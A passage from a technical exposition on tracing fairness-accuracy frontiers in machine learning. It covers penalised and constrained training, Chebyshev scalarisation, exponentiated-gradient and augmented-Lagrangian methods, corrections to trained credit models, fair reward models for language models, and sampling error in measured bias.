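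A penalty can also select the middle model if it applies only to bias above the budget. Minimising $L+\rho\max(0,\,B-b)$ with $b=0.10$ gives totals of 0.40, 0.36 and $0.30+0.10\rho$, so the middle model has the lowest total whenever $\rho$ exceeds 0.6. The lender has to repeat the minimisation for each budget, and the kink at $b$ can make training harder. Algorithms that update an ordinary multiplier can still alternate between the first and third models at this budget without settling on the middle one.

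Chai and colleagues impose the budget directly, but they optimise over error rates instead of model parameters. The four unknowns are the true-positive and true-negative rates of the two groups. Accuracy is a weighted sum of these rates, and the gaps for statistical parity and equalised odds are absolute values of such sums, so maximising accuracy under a budget is a small convex problem. They solve it for evenly spaced budgets, which avoids the problems of unsupported points and uneven spacing.

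The result is an upper bound on what one type of model can achieve, but the method doesn't produce a model that achieves it. To keep the bound realistic, Chai and colleagues cap accuracy, overall and within each group, at the best they obtained by ordinary training. On data about incomes, reoffending and face images, the bound for equalised odds stays almost flat as the budget tightens, while the bound for statistical parity falls noticeably. They conclude that equalised odds need not reduce accuracy.

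The flat curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because the problem as stated lets each group's two rates vary freely as long as the group's accuracy stays under the cap. If ordinary training gives an accuracy of 0.8 in both groups, setting all four rates to 0.8 meets every constraint and satisfies equalised odds exactly, even if no classifier can produce those rates.

Chai and colleagues also examine a lender that imposes both kinds of parity at once. Suppose both groups have the same true-positive rate $t$ and the same false-positive rate $f$, but different repayment rates $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$. Their approval rates then differ by $(\alpha_0-\alpha_1)(t-f)$, which is zero only if $t=f$. A classifier with $t=f$ approves people who would repay and people who would default at the same rate, so it can be no more accurate than giving everyone the same answer. With looser limits on the two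 measures, the lender can keep some of the accuracy.

### Chebyshev scalarisation

A different way of combining loss and bias can reach unsupported models. Wei and Niethammer (2021), in *The fairness-accuracy Pareto front*, point out that almost all methods that address fairness during training minimise a weighted sum, and so inherit its blind spots. They propose Chebyshev scalarisation, which minimises the larger of two weighted terms:

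$$\max\big\{(1-\lambda)\,\tilde L(\theta),\;\lambda\,\tilde B(\theta)\big\},\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1 .$$

Here $\tilde L$ and $\tilde B$ are the loss and bias, each rescaled so that its lowest attainable value is 0 and its highest value of interest is 1.

For the three models, the rescaled losses are 1, 0.6 and 0, and the rescaled biases are 0, 0.5 and 1. At $\lambda=0.5$ the larger terms are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5, so the middle model has the smallest. The same is true for every $\lambda$ between 0.375 and about 0.67. On a graph, the points with equal value form a right-angled corner instead of a straight line, and a corner can reach into a dent in the frontier that a line would miss.

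Every efficient model minimises this objective for some $\lambda$, but a dominated model can minimise it too. Suppose a fourth model has a loss of 0.36 and a bias of 0.11. At $\lambda=0.5$ its larger term is 0.3, the same as the middle model's, because the loss term is the larger one for both models and their small difference in bias has no effect. Wei and Niethammer therefore remove dominated models at the end.

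They argue that the method takes no more computation than a weighted sum, but it still has practical drawbacks. The rescaling requires the extreme values of both measures, which they estimate with preliminary training runs. Evenly spaced values of $\lambda$ again produce clumps, so they space the values roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Neural network training may also stop at a local minimum, as with any other objective. Because $\lambda$ is not the slope of the frontier, the lender can't read it as the loss that one more unit of bias reduction would add.

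### Rich model classes

The duality gap may be small enough to ignore if the model family is very flexible. To bound the gap, Chamon and colleagues first enlarge the family to include all averages of its models' outputs, and limits of such averages. The enlarged problem has no duality gap if the loss and the constraints are convex in the model's outputs and some model stays strictly below every budget.

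For classification, they show that the duality gap can vanish even without convexity. This requires that no single combination of features have positive probability, and that the model family include every rule that applies one of its models to some applicants and another to the rest. The six cells suggest why. If applicants in the 0.6 cell of group A also differ in some irrelevant feature, such as date of birth, a flexible enough rule can use birth dates to select 60% of them for approval. It achieves a gap of 0.2 between the groups and an error rate of 0.3217 without a lottery. But it still treats like cases differently, as the lottery does, and on grounds hardly easier to defend, so a zero duality gap doesn't answer the objection to randomising.

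The second step returns to the models that the lender can actually train. Let $\nu$ measure how closely a single model in the original family can approximate any member of the enlarged one, and let $M$ be the fastest rate at which the losses can change with the model's output. For one budget, Chamon and colleagues show that

$$\text{duality gap}\;\le\;(1+\tilde\omega)\,M\nu ,$$

where $\tilde\omega$ is the multiplier of the enlarged problem with a slightly tighter budget. If $M=1$, $\nu=0.01$ and $\tilde\omega=0.5$, the gap is at most 0.015. The bound is looser when the budget is expensive to meet, because $\tilde\omega$ is then large.

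A small gap means that the best penalised total is close to the right value, but the model that training returns could still exceed the budget, because the best multiplier may have several minimisers, some within the budget and some over it. Under stronger assumptions, including a main loss that is strongly convex in the model's outputs, Elenter and colleagues prove that every minimiser at the best multiplier has nearly the same constraint values as the solution of the enlarged problem. Their bound on the difference shrinks with the square root of $\nu$, so making $\nu$ a hundred times smaller makes the bound ten times smaller if nothing else changes. A lender with a rich enough family of models can then use a single model instead of randomising.

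These results are most useful for large neural networks, which can approximate a wide range of functions. They are less useful to a lender that adjusts an existing model through five or ten parameters, since the average of two adjusted models may be far from any model those parameters can produce. The results also apply to constraints that average a separate loss for each applicant, and the Wasserstein-1 bias is not such an average. Even for neural networks, Elenter and colleagues acknowledge that $\nu$ is generally hard to determine, so a developer can seldom calculate the bound for a particular model.

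## Algorithms that compute the frontier

To compute the whole frontier, a developer can minimise the penalised objective $L+\omega B$ over a grid of penalty weights and keep the best models. If the developer already has a bias budget, the algorithm can adjust the weight during training until the model meets it. Both approaches are hard to use with most training methods, which follow gradients, because acceptance rates change in jumps as the parameters change, and so do the outputs of a tree ensemble as its inputs change.

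### Correcting a trained model

Franks and Miroshnikov avoid retraining by starting from a finished model and subtracting a correction:

$$f(x;\theta)=f_*(x)-\theta_0-\sum_{j=1}^m\theta_j\,w_j(x).$$

Here $f_*(x)$ is the trained model's raw score, the log-odds of repayment. The functions $w_j$ are fixed in advance, and the algorithm learns only the coefficients $\theta$. Suppose an applicant has a raw score of 1.2, which means a repayment probability of 0.77. If the only correction subtracts $\theta_1=0.1$ times a feature whose value is 3, the score falls to 0.9 and the probability to 0.71.

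They try three sets of functions:

- Additive correction uses the features themselves, or polynomials of single features.
- Tree rebalancing uses the outputs of the ensemble's own trees, so that some trees count for more and others for less. An ensemble may contain a thousand trees, so the experiments use only the 40 combinations of trees that vary most across applicants.
- Shapley rebalancing uses each feature's contribution to the score. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a total among the players who produced it, and here the features are the players.

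None of these functions depends on the applicant's group, so the lender can score applicants without group data. The developer still needs that data to measure bias while fitting $\theta$.

The method works for tree ensembles because the corrected raw score is linear in $\theta$. A tree's output jumps when an applicant's income crosses one of its splits, but the algorithm changes only the coefficients and leaves incomes fixed. Raising $\theta_j$ by 0.01 lowers the score by $0.01\,w_j(x)$, no matter how many jumps $f_*$ has.

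Linearity also makes it easier to produce the reasons US lenders must give refused applicants. If the lender's explanation method is linear in the model, as Shapley values are, the explanation of a corrected score is the original explanation minus the sum over $j$ of $\theta_j$ times the explanation of $w_j$. The lender can compute these explanations once and combine them for any model on the frontier.

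### Giving the acceptance-rate gap a gradient

At a cut-off of 0.75, an applicant with a score of 0.70 counts as refused. Raising the score to 0.71 changes nothing, so the gradient of the acceptance rate is zero, and at the cut-off itself the rate jumps. Franks and Miroshnikov replace the yes-or-no indicator with a smooth step,

$$r_s(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-sz}},$$

where $z$ is the score minus the cut-off. With their setting of $s=20$, the applicant at 0.70 counts as 0.27 of an approval, and one at 0.80 counts as 0.73. Averaging these fractions within each group gives smoothed acceptance rates, whose difference has a gradient in $\theta$. Applicants close to the cut-off contribute most to it.

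A larger $s$ approximates the true indicator more closely but leaves fewer applicants with a useful gradient. The cut-offs that the algorithm checks must also be close together relative to the width of the step, and the experiments space them 1/129 apart.

In the experiments, training penalises the average squared gap over these cut-offs, although the charts show the Wasserstein-1 bias. Squaring makes the penalty smooth at parity, but it also means a finite penalty weight usually leaves some bias.

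### The sweep, step by step

Franks and Miroshnikov's Algorithm 1 puts these pieces together:

1. Compute $f_*(x)$ and every $w_j(x)$ for the training data once, and store them.
2. For each new penalty weight, start from whichever of the parameters recorded so far has the lowest penalised total at that weight.
3. Draw a random batch for the loss and a batch from each group for the bias, compute the gradient of $L+\omega B$, and move $\theta$ a small step against it. Repeat for 20 passes, recording the parameters, loss and bias at each pass.
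4. After the last weight, measure the bias and loss of all the recorded models on test data, and keep those on the lower convex envelope.

Each batch contains 1,024 applicants. Drawing separately from each group ensures that every estimate of bias includes members of small groups. With 21 weights and 20 passes, the algorithm produces 420 candidate models from one trained ensemble.

The weights are $\omega_j=Cj/(20-j)$ for $j=0,\dots,20$, where $C$ is a scaling constant. They rise from 0 to $C$ at $j=10$, $19C$ at $j=19$ and infinity at $j=20$. This spacing suits a squared measure of unfairness. On Chzhen and Schreuder's closed-form frontier, a weight of $\omega$ leaves a fraction $1/(1+\omega)^2$ of the original unfairness, which is $(1-j/20)^2$ when $C=1$. The square root of unfairness, which is in the same units as the predictions, then falls in equal steps. Cross-entropy and the averaged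 squared gap won't follow that formula exactly, but the grid should still spread the models better than equally spaced weights would.

### Bayesian search over rescaled features

Miroshnikov and colleagues (2021) also adjust a trained model, but they change its inputs. They identify the features that contribute most to the bias, then compress each one towards a chosen point. With a factor of 0.5 and a point of 50, incomes of 30 and 70 become 40 and 60. The model's scores on the compressed features are no longer accurate probabilities, so a final increasing transformation recalibrates them.

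Gradient descent can't tune these factors for a tree ensemble because the score is flat except where it jumps. Suppose a tree splits at an income of 65. For an applicant with an income of 70, a factor of 0.76 gives 65.2, which is above the split, and a factor of 0.74 gives 64.8, which is below it, so the score jumps between those two factors.

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the penalised totals (loss plus weighted bias) found so far, predicts the totals at untried settings, and tries a promising one next. Franks and Miroshnikov began with 100 random settings and took 50 further steps at each of 21 weights from 0 to 10. They reused the initial 100 for every weight, because the algorithm stores loss and bias separately and can recombine them.

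In the 2021 experiments on synthetic data, this search gave better results than two methods that vary hyperparameters. Miroshnikov and colleagues attributed the difference to the small effect that hyperparameters can have on bias.

Bayesian search works poorly with many parameters. On census data, Franks and Miroshnikov found that rescaling all the features gave a visibly worse frontier than rescaling only the five most biased ones. Rescaling all the features can produce every model that rescaling five can, so its true frontier can't be worse, and the search must have failed to find the better models.

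### Comparing five methods on five data sets

Franks and Miroshnikov compared their three corrections with feature rescaling and with optimal transport projection. The projection method first builds a model that uses group membership to give both groups the same score distribution. It then trains a new model to approximate those scores without using group membership. Finally, it blends the new model with the original uncorrected model in varying proportions, which requires no search over penalty weights.

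All the original models were CatBoost ensembles, a type of gradient-boosted trees. The researchers split each data set in half for training and testing.

| Data set | Records | Protected attribute | Starting Wasserstein-1 bias | Best trade-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic 1 | 20,000 | simulated | 0.1746 | Tree rebalancing and transport projection |
| Synthetic 2 | 20,000 | simulated | 0.1340 | Tree rebalancing and transport projection |
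| UCI Adult | 48,842 | gender | – | Transport projection and tree rebalancing |
| UCI Bank Marketing | 41,188 | age | 0.1903 | Transport projection |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | race | 0.1709 | All similar |

The Adult task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and the Bank Marketing task is to predict whether a customer opens a term deposit. The COMPAS model predicts the risk category that a commercial tool assigned to a defendant, not whether the defendant reoffended.

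On the synthetic data, additive correction, Shapley rebalancing and feature rescaling performed about equally. The true raw score is a weighted sum of five features. For such a score, subtracting a multiple of a feature, shrinking its contribution and shrinking the feature itself all change its weight, so the three methods search essentially the same family of scores. Tree rebalancing has 40 coefficients to adjust, and the projection method trains a new ensemble, so both can make finer corrections.

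The order changed on Bank Marketing, where tree rebalancing did worst because it overfitted. On Adult, additive correction was about as good as transport projection when measured by cross-entropy and Wasserstein-1 bias, but only about as good as Shapley rebalancing when measured by AUC and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. No method dominated throughout, but transport projection was the most consistent, so a gradient-based sweep isn't always the best way to build a frontier, even for a lender that can't use group membership.

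Franks and Miroshnikov also trained neural networks from scratch with the same kind of penalty. On Adult, even the best network predicted much worse than the CatBoost model, and the larger choice of parameters didn't make up for that. On Bank Marketing, where the gap between the two types of model was smaller, the networks beat several of the corrected ensembles. On COMPAS, the networks did about as well as the other models.

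### Adjusting the weight until the model meets a budget

With a fixed budget $b$, the developer can treat the weight as something to learn. If the current model has too much bias, the algorithm raises the weight, and if the model has bias to spare, it lowers the weight, though never below zero:

$$\omega_{t+1}=\max\{0,\;\omega_t+\eta\,(B(\theta_t)-b)\}.$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how strongly the weight responds. The family that shrinks scores towards their average gives a simple example. At a weight of $\omega$, its best model has a bias of $0.10-0.25\,\omega$. With a budget of 0.05 and a step size of 2, the updates are:

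| Step | Weight | Bias of the best model | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1000 | +0.1000 |
| 1 | 0.1000 | 0.0750 | +0.0500 |
| 2 | 0.1500 | 0.0625 | +0.0250 |
| 3 | 0.1750 | 0.0563 | +0.0125 |
| 4 | 0.1875 | 0.0531 | +0.0063 |

The weight approaches 0.2, the Lagrange multiplier for this budget. With a step size of 8, it would jump to 0.4, which removes all the bias, fall back to 0, and repeat the cycle forever. If the budget were 0.15, a starting weight of 0.1 would fall to 0 in one step and stay there, because the budget would be slack.

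The rule works because the lower bound described earlier, on the constrained minimum, has a slope in $\omega$ equal to the current model's bias minus the budget. Each update therefore moves the weight in the direction that raises the bound, towards the correct value, where the bound is highest.

Fully minimising the penalised objective after every update would take too much computation for a neural network, so developers usually alternate between one gradient step on the model and one on the weight. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, note that a fixed penalty is the special case $\eta=0$. They also suggest watching for a multiplier that keeps growing, which often means that no model in the family can meet the budget.

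The updates may not converge when the frontier isn't convex. For example, the three models from the previous section have bias and loss of $(0,0.40)$, $(0.10,0.36)$ and $(0.20,0.30)$. Suppose the budget is 0.10 and $\eta=1$. At a weight of 0.45, the third model has the lowest penalised total, and its excess bias of 0.10 raises the weight to 0.55. The first model then has the lowest total, and its unused budget of 0.10 lowers the weight back to 0.45. The algorithm alternates between these two models and never selects the second, even though it meets the budget exactly.

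### The exponentiated-gradient reduction

As the previous section showed, a lender that chose at random between the first and third models would meet this budget with a lower expected loss than the middle model. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) introduced an influential algorithm based on this principle.

Many earlier methods worked only for particular types of classifier, and others required each person's group membership when making a decision. Agarwal and colleagues wanted a method that could use any existing learning algorithm that can weight some mistakes more heavily than others. Their procedure turns the fairness penalty into these weights.

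Suppose the two groups are equally large, group A has the higher approval rate, and the current weight on the gap is 0.08. Approving someone from group A then costs an extra 0.16, and approving someone from group B earns a credit of 0.16. The learner can obtain the same effect by weighting the training examples:

| | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.84 | 1.16 |
| Group B | 1.16 | 0.84 |

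Refusing a good payer in group B is now a more serious mistake than refusing one in group A. If the weight on the gap rose above 0.5, approving a good payer in group A would be penalized more than refusing them, so the procedure would change that example's label to "refuse". An applicant's group affects only these training weights and labels, and the finished classifier needn't use it.

Agarwal and colleagues describe the training as a game. One player chooses a classifier to make the Lagrangian small, and the other chooses the multipliers to make it large. In each round, the learning algorithm finds the best classifier for the current multipliers. The other player then adds each constraint's violation, multiplied by a learning rate, to a running total $s_k$ and sets

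$$\omega_k=M\,\frac{e^{s_k}}{1+\sum_{j}e^{s_j}} .$$

This exponentiated-gradient step keeps every multiplier positive and their sum below the cap $M$, and it increases the multipliers of persistently violated constraints at the expense of the others. The algorithm stops when neither player could gain more than a chosen tolerance by deviating from the average of its choices so far.

The result is a randomised classifier because a stable pair of choices may not exist otherwise. With the three models, a player restricted to one model must choose the first or the third, and the opponent then gains by changing the weight. If the player instead gives each of those two models a probability of one half, the bias is exactly 0.10 and the opponent gains nothing by changing the weight. At a weight of 0.5, the two models have equal penalised totals, so the player choosing between them also gains nothing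 by changing the probabilities.

With an exact learner, the method guarantees the lowest training error of any randomised classifier within the constraints, up to the tolerance. But the lender has to keep the models from every round in order to draw from them. For larger models, according to *FIFA* (2022), developers therefore prefer a grid-search version, which tries a set of multipliers and returns one deterministic classifier.

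Users also need to know how the software defines its limit, because the gap between two groups can be twice the limit they enter. Agarwal and colleagues compare each group's approval rate with the overall rate. If the overall rate is 0.56 and the limit is 0.05, two equally large groups may have rates of 0.61 and 0.51, a gap of 0.10. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias mitigation methods, warns about this.

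### Keeping the true constraint when it has no gradient

Smoothing the acceptance rate lets a developer use gradient descent, but a model can satisfy the smoothed constraint while badly violating the real one. Suppose everyone in group 0 scores 0.52, everyone in group 1 scores 0.48, and the cut-off is 0.50. The lender approves all of group 0 and nobody in group 1, so the gap in acceptance rates is 1. The smooth step with $s=20$ gives rates of about 0.60 and 0.40, a gap of just under 0.20, so the model appears to meet a budget of 0.20.

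In *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018), Cotter, Jiang and colleagues use the smooth version only where the algorithm needs a gradient, an arrangement they call the proxy-Lagrangian. The algorithm updates the model's parameters using the gradient of a smoothed penalty, and updates the multipliers using the actual violation. In the example, the multiplier would rise in response to an excess gap of 0.80, even though there is no excess under the smoothed measure.

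The two players no longer minimize and maximize the same function, so the standard argument for the game doesn't apply. Cotter and colleagues prove separate guarantees, which assume a procedure that can find near-optimal models. Their final solution again chooses randomly among models, but it uses at most $m+1$ of them for $m$ constraints. A limit on the acceptance-rate gap in both directions counts as two constraints, so a lender would need to store at most three models.

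### The augmented Lagrangian

A developer who needs a single model can add a quadratic charge for missing the budget. The augmented Lagrangian for a bias budget is

$$L+\frac{1}{2\sigma}\Big(\max\{0,\;\omega+\sigma(B-b)\}^2-\omega^2\Big),$$

where $\sigma>0$ sets the strength of the quadratic part. As long as $\omega+\sigma(B-b)$ is positive, this equals

$$L+\omega(B-b)+\frac{\sigma}{2}(B-b)^2 .$$

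The method uses the same kind of multiplier update as before. Near the budget, however, the extra term penalizes deviations in either direction more heavily, so the method can reach models that no ordinary penalty weight selects. With $\omega=0.5$ and $\sigma=3$, the totals for the three models are 0.365, 0.360 and 0.365. The middle model now has the lowest total, and since its bias equals the budget, the multiplier stops changing.

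The quadratic term must be strong enough to offset the dent in the frontier, which here requires $\sigma>2$. The developer usually won't know this threshold in advance, and a very large $\sigma$ can make training unstable because small changes in bias then dominate the loss.

### Setting a budget for performance

Some organisations can more easily say how much accuracy they will give up than how much bias they will accept. They can minimise bias subject to a limit on loss, and this gives the same frontier wherever $V$ is strictly decreasing. In the shrinking family, a loss limit of 0.225 gives a model with a bias of 0.05, which is the same model that a bias budget of 0.05 gives.

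*Optimizing and Tuning Fairness in Machine Learning* (Fontana, Naretto and Monreale, 2025) combines a performance budget with fixed fairness targets. Its method, FairLAB, trains a neural network with an augmented Lagrangian. The performance budget $\beta$ is the largest permitted drop below the best performance recorded so far in the run. Raising $\beta$ gives the network more room to meet the fairness targets.

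FairLAB is designed for data in which people belong to several protected categories at once, such as married women of a particular race. These combinations create many small subgroups, so FairLAB divides the constraints among several learners, each assigned to one subgroup. At each round it tends to pick a learner whose constraints the current network violates most. Another constraint limits the Wasserstein-1 distance that the output distribution can move for subgroups that already meet or nearly meet their targets. Without it, progress for one subgroup could undo earlier progress for another.

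Fontana and colleagues tested FairLAB on census incomes (FolkTables), violent reoffending (Compas) and medical spending (MEPS). They aimed for a gap of at most 0.20 between any two subgroups. With combinations of two attributes and a $\beta$ of 0.05, FairLAB met the target in all 18 tests, nine for statistical parity and nine for equalised odds. Exponentiated gradient met it in five.

Combinations of three attributes were harder. This table gives the F1 score, a measure of predictive performance for which higher is better, followed by the largest gap in positive-prediction rates:

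| Performance budget | FolkTables | Compas | MEPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained network | 0.77, 0.50 | 0.69, 0.75 | 0.81, 0.59 |
| 0.05 | 0.72, 0.30 | 0.64, 0.31 | 0.76, 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.68, 0.20 | 0.62, 0.25 | 0.75, 0.17 |
| 0.15 | 0.65, 0.17 | 0.58, 0.19 | 0.71, 0.18 |

A budget of 0.05 was enough to reach the fairness target on MEPS, while a budget of 0.15 was necessary on Compas. Raising the MEPS budget from 0.10 to 0.15 made both measures worse, so varying $\beta$ doesn't guarantee efficient models.

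A method that meets its target more often doesn't necessarily have a better frontier either. On Compas, FairLAB with a budget of 0.05 dominated exponentiated gradient, which had an F1 of 0.60 and a gap of 0.43. On MEPS, neither method dominated the other, because exponentiated gradient kept an F1 of 0.79 with a gap of 0.36.

The final loss of performance can also exceed the performance budget, $\beta$. With $\beta$ set to 0.10 and seven equalised-odds requirements imposed together on FolkTables, the F1 score fell to 0.60, which is 0.17 below that of the unconstrained network. One reason may be that FairLAB measures the drop from the best performance in its own run. It also enforces the budget through multipliers, which encourage compliance but don't guarantee it.

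In the three-attribute tests on FolkTables, exponentiated gradient took 1.2 hours, FairLAB took 2.4 hours, and COSMOS, which learns a range of trade-offs at once, took 2.2 days.

### Fixed penalties or constraints

Ramirez and colleagues argue that developers should stop using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. A penalty weight sets a trade-off rather than the level that a law or policy requires. If the developer chooses the wrong weight, training solves the wrong problem even when it converges well.

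They illustrate the worst case by minimising $\cos x$ subject to $\sin x\le\varepsilon$, with $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$. The frontier is a quarter-circle that bulges outwards. For $\varepsilon=0.5$, the lowest possible loss is 0.87, but every weight below 1 gives a loss of 0 and violates the limit, and every weight above 1 gives a loss of 1 and a constraint value of 0. Ordinary multiplier updates also fail because they oscillate or get stuck at an endpoint. Ramirez and colleagues found the right answer at every limit they tested by damping the updates, so that the multiplier responds to changes in the violation as well as its size. This is equivalent to using an augmented Lagrangian.

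Their second argument concerns how many training runs it takes to find a good weight. In one experiment, they needed seven runs to find a penalty that made a neural network use at most half of its connections. In another, they trained a linear classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights from 0 to 100, and none of the resulting models came within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for the multiplier, 15 of the models did. Those 15 were 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the penalised model closest to the target.

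That comparison shows that step sizes are easier to choose than weights, but a penalty might still have worked. The multiplier settled at 1.83, between two neighbouring weights on the grid, 1 and 2.15. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer grid might have found a suitable weight.

They also object that penalties weaken accountability. A company that raises its bias budget from 0.05 to 0.08 has visibly relaxed a requirement. Lowering a penalty weight may have the same effect but looks like routine tuning.

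Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge much of the case for penalties. A penalty suits a quantity that the developer wants to discourage but that has no clear threshold. It also works with ordinary training software, and moderate tuning often gives acceptable results. Constrained training can oscillate or diverge, especially when small batches give noisy estimates of the violation, and damping adds more settings to tune. Neither approach ensures that a model that meets a requirement on training data will meet it on new data.

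A sweep is most useful when nobody has set the bias budget yet, because it shows the available compromises before anyone has to commit to one. Franks and Miroshnikov want developers to produce models with a range of bias levels so that the lender can choose among them later. A constrained run with a budget of 0.05 gives the lender only one model, and if the lender prefers 0.03, the developer has to run it again.

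The argument about compute is also weaker for a sweep over corrections to a trained model. Ramirez and colleagues count full training runs, but Algorithm 1 trains the ensemble once and reuses its stored outputs for every weight. As for accountability, a lender can use the penalty only to generate candidate models, then set a limit after seeing the sweep, publish the limit and reject every model that exceeds it.

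A developer could also run a constrained method for a series of bias budgets. In principle this is better than a sweep of weights, because it gives evenly spaced bias levels and can reach unsupported points. In practice, the advantage depends on how reliably the constrained runs converge. A constraint seems better suited to a lender with a fixed legal limit and a large neural network. A sweep is simpler and probably good enough if the lender is exploring corrections to an existing credit model.

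### Fair reward models for language models

Developers of language models have begun to use the same methods. After initial training, they often ask people which of two responses they prefer and use these preferences to train a reward model, which scores responses. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. If the reward model predicts some groups' preferences better than others', the language model may inherit the disparity.

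*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) adds constraints to the reward model's training. For each pair of responses, the model assigns a probability to the one the person preferred. The paper's version of statistical parity requires the average of this probability to be nearly equal across demographic groups.

Ten groups form 45 pairs. To save computation, Choi and colleagues compare each group only with one reference group, which leaves nine comparisons. Two groups that are each within 0.05 of the reference can still differ from each other by 0.10.

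Training follows Cotter and colleagues' general scheme, in which an inner loop fits the reward model for the current multipliers and an outer loop raises the multipliers of violated constraints, keeping each between zero and a cap. Choi and colleagues constrain average probabilities because hard choices have no useful gradient. This proxy can understate the true violation, although they state that it is an upper bound. If the model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.52 for every pair in one group and 0.48 for every pair in another, the averages differ by only 0.04, but the model ranks every pair correctly in the first group and none in the second.

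The output has a similar problem. The algorithm returns the average of the parameters from all its rounds, but the game-theoretic argument supports choosing one of the models at random. The two are not equivalent for a neural network, so the fairness guarantee that Choi and colleagues give for the averaged model seems doubtful.

The experimental results are more encouraging. Choi and colleagues trained reward models based on three small language models and tested them on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. Some are ambiguous, and the correct answer to these is "unknown". With the statistical parity constraint, the bias score on ambiguous questions fell from 14.7 to 6.8 for Gemma-2-2B, from 11.9 to 9.2 for Phi-3-Mini and from 11.4 to 9.1 for Qwen-2.5-1.5B. Accuracy on those questions fell by 0.7 percentage points for Gemma and rose for the other two. The equalised-odds constraint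 had much less effect, reducing Gemma's score only to 13.0.

In these tests the reward model picked the answers itself, so the results are only indirect evidence about a language model trained on its scores. Choi and colleagues also traced a frontier of accuracy against fairness violation for Gemma by varying the penalty for departing from the original language model, not the weight on bias. A heavy penalty keeps the original model's abilities but also its biases, while a light one gives the fairer reward model more influence.

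## Estimating the frontier from finite data

A lender never sees the frontier function $V$ itself, only losses and biases measured on a sample of people. Three curves are easy to confuse:

- The best possible curve gives the lowest loss that any decision rule could attain on the whole population at each level of bias. Menon and Williamson's frontier is of this kind.
- The family's frontier, $V$, gives the lowest loss attainable on the population within the lender's own model family.
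- The measured curve gives the lowest loss recorded on a test set among the models the lender actually trained.

The measured curve can lie above or below the other two, because poor training raises it and a lucky sample lowers it. Wilms and Heitz describe how to draw a frontier by trying a grid of approval thresholds in each group and discarding the dominated combinations. If the lender knew everyone's true repayment probability, this method would approximate the best possible curve. Applied to decisions and outcomes in a test set, it gives only an estimate.

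### Sampling error in measured bias

Suppose a lender approves half of each group, so the true acceptance-rate gap is zero. In a sample of $n_0$ and $n_1$ people, the measured difference between the groups' approval rates has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)\Big(\frac1{n_0}+\frac1{n_1}\Big)},\qquad p=0.5.$$

With 100 people per group, the standard error of the measured gap is 0.071. The average absolute gap is about 0.8 times as large, or 0.056, even though the lender treats the groups identically. The table also shows how often a sample would mislead a lender with a bias budget of 0.05.

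| People per group | Average measured gap if the true gap is 0 | Chance that a model with no gap fails | Chance that a model with a gap of 0.10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.056 | 44% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 2% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

With 100 people per group, a test against this budget is therefore close to useless. The size of the smaller group largely determines the error. With 1,130 people in one group and 19,460 in the other, the average measured gap for a fair model is 0.012, and doubling the larger group barely changes that average.

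The Wasserstein-1 bias has the same problem because it averages absolute gaps over cut-offs. If both groups' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, samples of 100 from each group give an average measured bias of about 0.044, even though the true bias is zero.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that many common measures of disparity between groups are wrong on average as well as noisy. They propose a corrected estimate of how much a model's performance varies across groups. On a real data set, the disparities were statistically significant with the uncorrected measures but not with the corrected estimates.

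The expected measured value of a squared gap is the true squared gap plus the sampling variance, so the developer can correct the measurement by estimating the variance and subtracting it. Franks and Miroshnikov use an unbiased version of their squared penalty in training. An absolute gap has no equally simple correction.

### Why a budget met in training can fail on new data

A constrained algorithm usually reduces the training bias only to the budget, because reducing it further would raise the loss. Even if the model's true bias equalled the budget, its measured bias on a fresh sample would exceed the budget about half the time. The true bias is usually higher than the budget, since training also favours models that look fair by chance on the training sample.

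*Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018) warns developers to expect slight constraint violations on new data. Violations can also be large. On one business data set in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, models from the proxy-Lagrangian methods had violations of 0 to 0.095 in training but 0.075 to 0.19 in testing. On census data, one of the randomised classifiers had much lower violations than the unconstrained model in training and validation, but did no better on test error or test violations. One of the census constraints concerned Black people with the positive outcome, and the training set contained only 345 of them. On the larger data sets, training and test results were much closer.

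*Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) reports the same pattern for neural networks on the COMPAS data, with gender as the protected attribute. All the fairness methods it compared had noticeably more bias on test data than on training data, especially when the training set was small.

One remedy is to treat the multiplier like a hyperparameter and set it on separate data. The algorithm fits the model's parameters on one sample, measures the violation on another, and uses that measurement to update the multiplier. If the budget is 0.05 and the model has a gap of 0.05 on the first sample but 0.08 on the second, the multiplier rises. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* analyzes a version of this method and gives bounds that don't depend on the model's complexity. The simpler version, which only gives the two players separate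 data, seems to work well as a heuristic. In both versions, repeated updates can eventually overfit the second sample too.

A lender can also leave a margin for sampling error. Suppose it wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a model whose true gap exceeds 0.05. If approval rates are near one half, it should require a measured gap of at most 0.013 with 1,000 people per group, or 0.038 with 10,000. This calculation holds only if the lender chose the model before looking at the sample.

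### Choosing frontier models on the test set

Comparing many models on one test set introduces a further error. Suppose 20 models all have a true gap of 0.10, and the lender measures each on 1,000 people per group. If the measurement errors were independent, the smallest measured gap would average about 0.058. The lender would pick that model, but its gap on a new sample would be near 0.10. Models from the same sweep make similar decisions, so their errors are correlated, which reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it.

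Franks and Miroshnikov use a sweep, Algorithm 1, to select frontier models on the test set. Their published curves show those models' results on the same test set, so the curves are likely to be somewhat too favourable. Franks and Miroshnikov also used the test set to decide when to stop training the original models and which hyperparameters to keep.

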